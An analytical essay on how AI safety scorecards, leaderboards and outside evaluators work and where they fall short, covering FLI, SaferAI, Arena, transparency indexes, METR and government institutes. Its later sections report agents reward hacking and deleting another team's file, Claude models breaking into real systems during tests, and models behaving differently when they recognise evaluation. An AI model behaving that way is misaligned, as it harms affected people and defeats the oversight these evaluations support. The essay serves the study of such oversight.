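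AI Lab Watch provides a stronger contrast, giving Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta only 5%, as Stelling and colleagues reported. But it is not fully independent either. The institute uses AI Lab Watch's research tracker, and SaferAI's researchers cited AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 had exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. Because the three scorecards share material, they amount to fewer than three independent assessments.

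The graders also work together. Trager from the institute's 2026 panel, Jessica Newman from its summer 2025 panel, and Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray from SaferAI all co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Writing papers together is normal in a small field and nobody needs to avoid it, but it means that these graders learn about risk management partly from one another.

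SaferAI publishes its reasoning for each score, with quotations from the framework, so outsiders can check individual judgements, which the institute's confidential grades don't allow. But SaferAI has its own conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. The institute doesn't grade G42, so any leniency towards the company would not have affected the institute's index.

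### The institute's own interests

The institute advocates AI regulation as well as grading developers. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation was to blame for the poor grades of December 2025. Bad grades strengthen the case for regulation, so the institute has some reason to want them. It also grades companies on their stance towards AI safety laws, about which it has strong views.

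Two indicators raise a more specific concern because they give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reasonably think such a ban unwise and still manage its models carefully, so the second indicator partly measures agreement with the institute.

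The effect on the scores is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in information sharing equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score. A company that received an F instead of an A on both indicators would lose about 0.13 points. That is much less than Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI, but more than either company needed to reach the next letter grade. If every company declined to endorse the statement, the indicator would lower all the scores without affecting the ranking.

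The survey might matter more as a source of evidence. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used it to share details of whistleblowing policies they had not published. The five companies that answered in 2026 also had the five highest scores. This doesn't prove that answering raised their grades, because companies with more to show have more reason to answer. A year earlier, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came first and third without answering, while Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered and got an F.

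The institute relies on donors and, unlike Arena, does not sell services to the companies it grades. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made its largest gift in 2021, in tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, years before he founded xAI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. xAI now has an F and Anthropic has the top grade, so these ties don't suggest a simple pattern of favours. Readers should still know about Tallinn's investment, because companies and journalists repeat Anthropic's first place more than any other result.

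The main safeguard is that outside reviewers set the grades. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes the full evidence they saw, including the companies' survey answers, so a company that thinks the staff misread a policy can point to the exact entry. Staff also gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary pledges and might otherwise look worse than they are.

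Reviewers with no financial conflict may still have settled views. On the web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the reviewer David Krueger called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Their judgements may well be correct. But if the institute tends to choose people who are already alarmed, the panel could be too harsh on every company, and averaging their grades would not reveal it. Such a bias would affect the companies' ranking less than the claim that even the leaders fall short.

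The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses little. SaferAI has the same difficulty. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, even though xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

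### Who uses the grades

The most visible users of the index are journalists. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was based on the summer 2026 edition, and The Independent reported the previous edition's finding that no company scored above a D for existential safety. The institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that have featured earlier editions. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, a July 2025 newsletter to more than 44,000 subscribers, promoted the index's results alongside SaferAI's ratings. Readers could easily have taken these as two separate assessments, although that edition of the index had incorporated SaferAI's.

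The grades also reach people who buy AI products or shares. Enterprise DNA, a business training company, recommended the index to leaders choosing AI suppliers and told them that OpenAI had slipped from a C+, a fall of 0.03 points. Stocktwits, a site for retail investors, printed the summer 2025 grades next to the stock symbols of Alphabet and Meta. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautioned that the panel's concern over military work is not evidence that such work alone makes a model unsafe. This coverage makes it likely that buyers and investors rely on the grades, but none of these articles describes one who changed a decision because of a grade.

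Evidence that the index has changed companies' behaviour is also thin. In July 2025, the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies in full, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so. The advice may have helped, but Anthropic had other reasons to act. California had meanwhile passed a law that protects AI workers who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists revealed that the company restricted what employees could say.

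Companies ignored much of the other advice. The institute had asked all of them for a first concrete plan to control human-level AI, but in 2026 its reviewers found that even the three strongest had no explicit strategy. DeepSeek and Z.ai still had no safety framework. xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version, but Stelling and colleagues found that the company had removed specific capability thresholds.

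The institute can most plausibly claim to have improved the response to its survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer in summer 2025, but all three did in 2026. Outsiders learned more about these companies as a result. However, answering also earns credit on the index, and a company can do it without changing how it tests or releases a model.

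## How developers respond to published scores

A low grade gives a developer a reason to improve either the practice the grader meant to assess or only the evidence the grader looks at.

Sociologists have closely studied how American law schools respond to the annual rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes schools that moved applicants with weak test scores into part-time programmes, because the ranking counted only full-time students. Others gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates, which raised the school's employment rate but did little for the graduates' careers. Espeland and Sauder use the term reactivity for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Many of the lawyers and academics who rated schools' reputations also knew little about most of the schools, so each year's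 ranking influenced the ratings that went into the next one.

Published scores can also lead to real improvement. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found gaps about as large as those the first audit had reported for the other three. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison as a model for judging the effect of its own scores. Industry-wide progress would have helped Amazon and Kairos too, so the first audit probably caused much of the improvement. But both audits used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may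 have come from preparing for the test.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

A foundation model is a large AI model that companies adapt for many products. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities began scoring the companies that build foundation models on how much they disclose about those models. The researchers explained in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they hoped to encourage companies to share more. The index does not measure safety.

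The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run used and whether it names the outside organisations that evaluated the model's risks. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. They send the draft scores to the company, which can contest them or supply more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators at this stage, and that scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

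A company can raise its score by answering the researchers' emails. This is largely the purpose of the grading, because the researchers publish the answers, although it would be a flaw in most other grading schemes.

| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | The companies | 58 |
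| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 derived from old ones, 9 unchanged | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 |

Most of the rise in 2024 came from developers disclosing more. The indicators had not changed, and the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, so newcomers account for only about two points of the 21-point rise. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of the remaining gain may have come from already public facts that the researchers missed in 2023.

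Not all the new information was valuable. Several companies, for example, clarified that they had not used human workers to create training data. The original rules also gave a point for describing a model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". The researchers later decided that such answers were useless and tightened the rules for 2025.

The average then fell by 17 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reported the fall and noted that the criteria had changed, but the change in the mix of companies scored mattered more. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only six points, from about 55 to 49. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

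In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that agreed to submit a report. In 2025 they also scored six that did not, using public information. The seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 averaged 54, close to the 2024 average of 58. The 2024 average was high partly because the most secretive companies could opt out.

The remaining six points are harder to explain because 91 of the 100 indicators were new or different, but Wan and colleagues give examples of companies that became more secretive about the same facts. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 models, and its score fell from 60 to 31. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history.

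IBM's high score reflected greater openness than its competitors showed. In 2025 the researchers gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM answer followed the example's format, which could suggest box-ticking. But IBM's answers also contained facts that most companies keep secret. For instance, it estimated that one of its models had cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data.

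A company gets the same point for publishing a bad test result as for publishing a good one. It can also get a point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. A buyer could use high scores to find companies that will answer questions, but would still have to read the answers to judge whether a model is safe.

The index seems to have led to some disclosures that matter for safety. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US government found that 11 had published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed these protections, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the size of the effect.

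The largest developers seem less interested in a high score. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI ranked fourth to seventh, and Meta ranked ninth of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom but see little to gain from reaching the top. Companies can also stop cooperating. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

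A developer's score also depends on which model the grader examines. The 2025 index gave OpenAI 35 out of 100 based on o3, whose weights are secret. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU AI Act. Two open-weight OpenAI models tied for third place with 31 out of 42. Meta's small Llama 3.2 models got the same score, although the 2025 index had given Meta only 31 out of 100 based on Llama 4. Both sets of results may be right, but a company with several models can quote whichever result suits it.

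The latest edition of the index is from December 2025. If scores rise in the next one, the improvement will be difficult to credit to the index, because companies may soon earn points simply by obeying the law. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers matched some of the index's indicators to the official template. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write the EU's code of practice for AI models.

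### Arena and the best of many attempts

Arena turns its users' votes into one score per model. Counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rate sports teams. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B). On Arena's scale, the chance is

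1 / (1 + 10^((s(B) − s(A))/400)).

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. Two models can be compared without ever meeting, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But the method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

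Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some developers were breaking this assumption with Arena's permission. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected live comparisons to identify unreleased models competing under code names. In the first three months of 2025 they found ten such models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images.

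A developer could test several private variants of a model, publish the best score and withdraw the other variants. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, which suggests that only some developers knew about the option. Bond issuers do something similar when they choose among rating agencies, a practice known as ratings shopping.

Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their argument, but the central part is simple arithmetic.

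Suppose a developer enters several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each version's measured score is its true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the published score will exceed the true score by an average of about 0.85σ with three versions, 1.5σ with ten, and 2σ with 27.

To see how much this could matter on Arena, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052. Arena gave both scores a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these were 95% intervals, each score's standard error, σ, was about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The 17-point gap was therefore ordinary luck, but it was enough for four other models to rank between the two copies.

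With the same σ, the best of three identical entries would gain about 9 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 22. A model with a 22-point lead wins only 53% of the time, so users would hardly notice the difference, but that lead would be enough to move the model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Real variants differ from one another. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A developer that picks the higher of two such scores is probably choosing the version that Arena's users prefer, as well as the luckier one. The part of the score due to luck should shrink as people vote on the released model, and would disappear if Arena discarded the earlier votes. Users would still prefer that version, but a model can be popular with Arena's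 users without being safe.

How much Meta gained is unknown because Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of its private variants. Their simulations help little because the reported gains conflict. They write in one place that testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, and in another that testing ten adds about 100. More attempts cannot produce a smaller gain under the same conditions, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two rest on different assumptions.

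Frequent testing also gives developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they trained a model on different mixtures of examples, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely follow Arena's. The model improved little on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already warned that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

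Arena rejected the charge of unfairness. It told the news site TechCrunch in April 2025 that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that one developer's decision to run more tests did not wrong the others. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. The argument that anyone could submit more models is only convincing if every developer knew about the option. A model's being unavailable to the public is a fair reason to withhold its score, but Arena could still say how many variants a developer had tried.

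Earlier that month, Arena had promised to update its rules after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. If the variants were equally good, that limit would cut the expected advantage from 2σ to 0.85σ, but a developer could get around it by testing three variants and then three more. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the advantage themselves.

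Strict rules could annoy the developers that are also Arena's customers. An inflated Arena score can also affect other gradings. For example, the Future of Life Institute chose the companies in its index partly by their Arena rankings.

### What a refusal score leaves out

Artificial Analysis, a company best known for comparing the ability, speed and price of AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. It has little in common with the Future of Life Institute's similarly named AI Safety Index, in which reviewers judge companies. Artificial Analysis tests whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

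Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five evaluations. Four adapt public tests:

- FORTRESS contains requests for help with threats to public safety and national security.
- CyberSecEval covers cyberattacks.
- OR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.
- Iris Safety is another public safety test.

Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when a user tries common tricks to get an answer. The overall score is a weighted average that counts refusing harmful requests more than answering harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model could get top marks by refusing everything.

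The index is designed to start with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with biological weapons or the abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where people disagree about the right answer, and data privacy, where context matters a great deal. It does not yet test sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) or whether an agent can be tricked into misusing its tools. It also does not grade a developer's security or its plans for more capable models.

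Artificial Analysis published the index alongside a list of risks it had drawn up with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Both companies develop AI models and sell chips or cloud services that other developers use. Several smaller developers supported the list, including AI21 Labs, Inflection, NAVER, Nous Research and Reflection. Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified the harms in the first version as the most concerning.

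This gave some developers influence over which risks the index measures first. There is no sign that they used it to protect their own models, and few people would object to the harms they chose. The omissions are reasonable for a first attempt, because refusals are much easier to score than manipulation. But developers have an interest in keeping some of the postponed subjects off the index. A model that flatters its users may keep more of them, so a sycophancy test could penalise behaviour that makes money. How soon Artificial Analysis adds such tests will be better evidence of the partners' influence than what the first version left out.

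A developer could raise its score without making its model much safer. Since four of the five evaluations adapt public tests, it could train the model to refuse those questions and others with similar wording. The model might still help someone who phrased the same request in an unusual way. A developer could also train against only the most common tricks. Private questions, replaced regularly, would make both tactics less useful.

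Filters complicate comparisons between proprietary and open-weight models. Artificial Analysis tests a proprietary model through its developer's own service, including any filter that blocks dangerous requests before the model answers. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without such filters, which reflects what a determined attacker could do, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out. But a developer of a proprietary model can raise its score by improving the filter without changing the model. This benefits the public as long as the filter stays on, but it offers no protection if someone steals the weights or the developer runs the model internally without the filter.

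### Other trackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day as Artificial Analysis launched its own tracker. Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some of the benchmarks also test whether safeguards hold, including against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan also supported Artificial Analysis' list of risks, so the two projects are not wholly separate. But Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which makes them harder to train on, and it also tests how agents behave when nobody has asked them for anything harmful.

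One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A refusal test would miss this kind of failure. Models from the same company can also differ widely. In Gray Swan's results, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

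When test questions are private, outsiders cannot easily check whether the test is fair. This matters more when the grader has ties to a company it grades. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model has the lowest cheating rate. Anthropic's models also did well, so the result doesn't look like simple favouritism. An independent group could settle the matter by repeating a sample of the tests.

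FAR.AI, the non-profit that caps its income from developers, measures how much it would cost to break a model's safeguards reliably. In July 2026 it tested four models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Developers would find it harder to improve this result by having a model memorise questions, because the attacker keeps trying new approaches until one works or the money runs out. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents what developers publish about their models as a set of trading cards that point out gaps in the safety evidence.

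These trackers measure different enough things that a developer would struggle to improve all its results with one trick. Training a model to refuse more requests would not reduce its cheating on ordinary work, and a better filter would not fill the gaps in a system card. But a developer can still advertise its best result and ignore the rest, much as Meta could choose among its 27 variants.

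## The small group of evaluators with early access to models

Public trackers mostly test models that customers can already use. A few evaluators get access earlier, when a bad result can still change a release. They include METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and the British and American government institutes. Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily and on varying terms, so two tests described in the same system card may have been run with very different access.

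### Ten working days with a new model

METR (2026), for example, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, under an unpaid agreement. The evaluation covered only the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the controls around it, and let METR interview an employee. For ten business days METR could also send the model requests and read its written reasoning. In that time METR ran a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

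METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR disclosed this arrangement when it posted the summary on its site. It also said that its tests only complemented the other evidence, much of which came from Anthropic. The system card passage is therefore largely an outside opinion of what Anthropic reported about itself.

Evaluators must rely on developers for some facts, because a test cannot reveal everything about how a company trained a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered what METR calls an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

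An evaluator's questions can also help the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unpublished material from Anthropic and drafts of its own report. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal misunderstandings about training methods that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Government institutes sometimes test a model with its protections removed, so that filters don't hide what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left the internet connection on, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The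 institute published an account in August 2026, and both it and Anthropic published further investigations in October. Having accounts from both was useful because the institute's own set-up had contributed to the incident.

### Access without a fee

METR charged nothing for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, but it will need Anthropic's permission to test the next model early. An evaluator without early access can test models only after release, so it loses the chance to influence the release, and probably some of its appeal to donors and staff.

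In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

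So far, METR does not seem to have lost its access to Anthropic for criticizing the company. In the spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published the review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. In October, Anthropic expanded METR's access. But this is only one developer, and its chief executive had just made a public promise. This example also doesn't show whether evaluators soften their wording or avoid awkward subjects to keep their access, and if a developer never invited an evaluator back, there would be no later reviews to compare.

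The American institute has a stronger position because it is part of the Department of Commerce. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A developer would hesitate to refuse access to part of a department that can stop its sales. Being in the department could also lead the institute to focus on whatever matters most to trade and security officials.

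Personal ties are harder to regulate than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes the disclosure with approval but thinks it understates the problem, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally count as conflicted. People also move between organisations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. David Krueger, who helps grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute.

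Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This is stricter than the rule Brundage and colleagues proposed for auditors. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator because it also has a business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers, which a ban on equity would not cover.

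Outsiders have few places to look up ties between evaluators and developers. The Future of Life Institute's survey includes six questions about outside testing before release, but only five companies answered the survey.

### METR's October 2026 review

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

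Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Two others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude, which few readers would consider independent.

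Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

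A reader who knew only that METR and Anthropic both judged the risk "low" would miss most of this. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, the verdict may not hold for a more capable model, even one with the same training and safeguards.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who graded the monitoring from the public report would probably have been too generous. Anthropic can also be unaware of its own problems. According to ai.rud.is, it downgraded an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. Until then, no outsider who relied on Anthropic's description could have known about the gap.

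Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method after hearing from the company, but changed none of its conclusions. This is good evidence that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic was willing to let it, but much weaker evidence about reviews in general, because the public may never hear about a review that a developer vetoes. The published reviews could therefore be more favourable to developers than reviews overall.

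### More access, fewer published reasons

The terms changed that same month, when six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could no longer veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that it could still require them to remove sensitive information.

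In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and the redactions may not have hidden anything embarrassing. Still, readers could check much less of the evidence than they could for the October review, although the evidence METR had was much better.

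METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they can see how much they are relying on METR's word. Redactions are not always this important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, says that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing further that was important to its conclusions.

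The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

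In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Together, METR's two reviews of the August report suggest that access changes the details of a judgement more than its overall conclusion, at least while the risk stays low. A company or a government would need those details to act before the overall conclusion changes.

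### When evaluators use the same test

Access does not help much if the test is faulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. One evaluation partner built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected. If several evaluators had used those tests, they could all have mistaken a real attack for a simulated one.

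Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some transcripts, including one containing the fourth incident. Staff found these while preparing transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of outside review helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The size of that search is also relevant to Gyges's complaint about staffing. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. Six visiting evaluators could not read a meaningful share of these. They would have to sample them or use an AI model too, and if they used Claude, they might miss whatever Anthropic's search missed.

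A more general problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it takes the work to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it never recognised the tests, an evaluator would have less than a 1% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each run as a test, independently of the others, that chance would rise to about 61%. More evaluators would still help, because the chance that three evaluators with 100 runs each would all see no misbehaviour is only 22%.

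Additional evaluators help far less if their tests look alike. Suppose three evaluators use the same test, and there is a 90% chance that something about its format always reveals to the model that it is being tested. There is then about a 90% chance that all three will report good behaviour, and the same would be true of thirty evaluators. To learn more, they would need tests that look different from one another, or evidence from work that people really wanted done, such as the user sessions behind Arena's Alignment Index.

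Evaluators and developers both know about this weakness. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised a similar worry about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, after reading five passages left out of the public report and getting answers to more than two dozen questions. Access to a model's written reasoning can help, because a model sometimes mentions that it suspects a test. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so evaluators who all rely on that reasoning would share this blind spot too.

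Evaluators sometimes share tests openly. METR and Epoch AI jointly built MirrorCode, a test in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR (2026) told its supporters that current agents could complete such tasks, even ones that would take a person weeks. If both organisations cite MirrorCode, the reader has still seen the result of only one test.

### Joint tests by government institutes

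Joint testing by several governments may produce fewer independent judgements than the number of participants suggests. A network of ten government bodies has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published documents and found that, in all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

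In the language tests, Singapore's institute ran the models for all ten languages on its own platform. It also wrote the guide for the people who judged the answers, supplied the score calculator and led the analysis. Kenya's institute judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. Its staff could notice harms that an English speaker would miss, and they did find models that gave partial harmful instructions alongside a disclaimer. But if Singapore's institute had set up a model wrongly, the error could have affected every language.

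Suppose that half (another invented figure) of the variance in ten national teams' errors came from their shared platform, guide and calculator. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the ten teams would count as about 1.8 independent judges. The human judging would still add some information, mostly about the language in question.

The agent exercise was less centralised. Singapore and Britain led it, and Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran tests or variations, so at least six of the nine participants ran models. Separate runs are better evidence than a list of participants' names because a fault on one institute's computers won't necessarily appear on another's, though errors in the tasks or scoring could still affect them all.

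Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but a lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute taking part, and Kenya's had no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the poor scoring, but the people most likely to spot such errors could not correct the tools.

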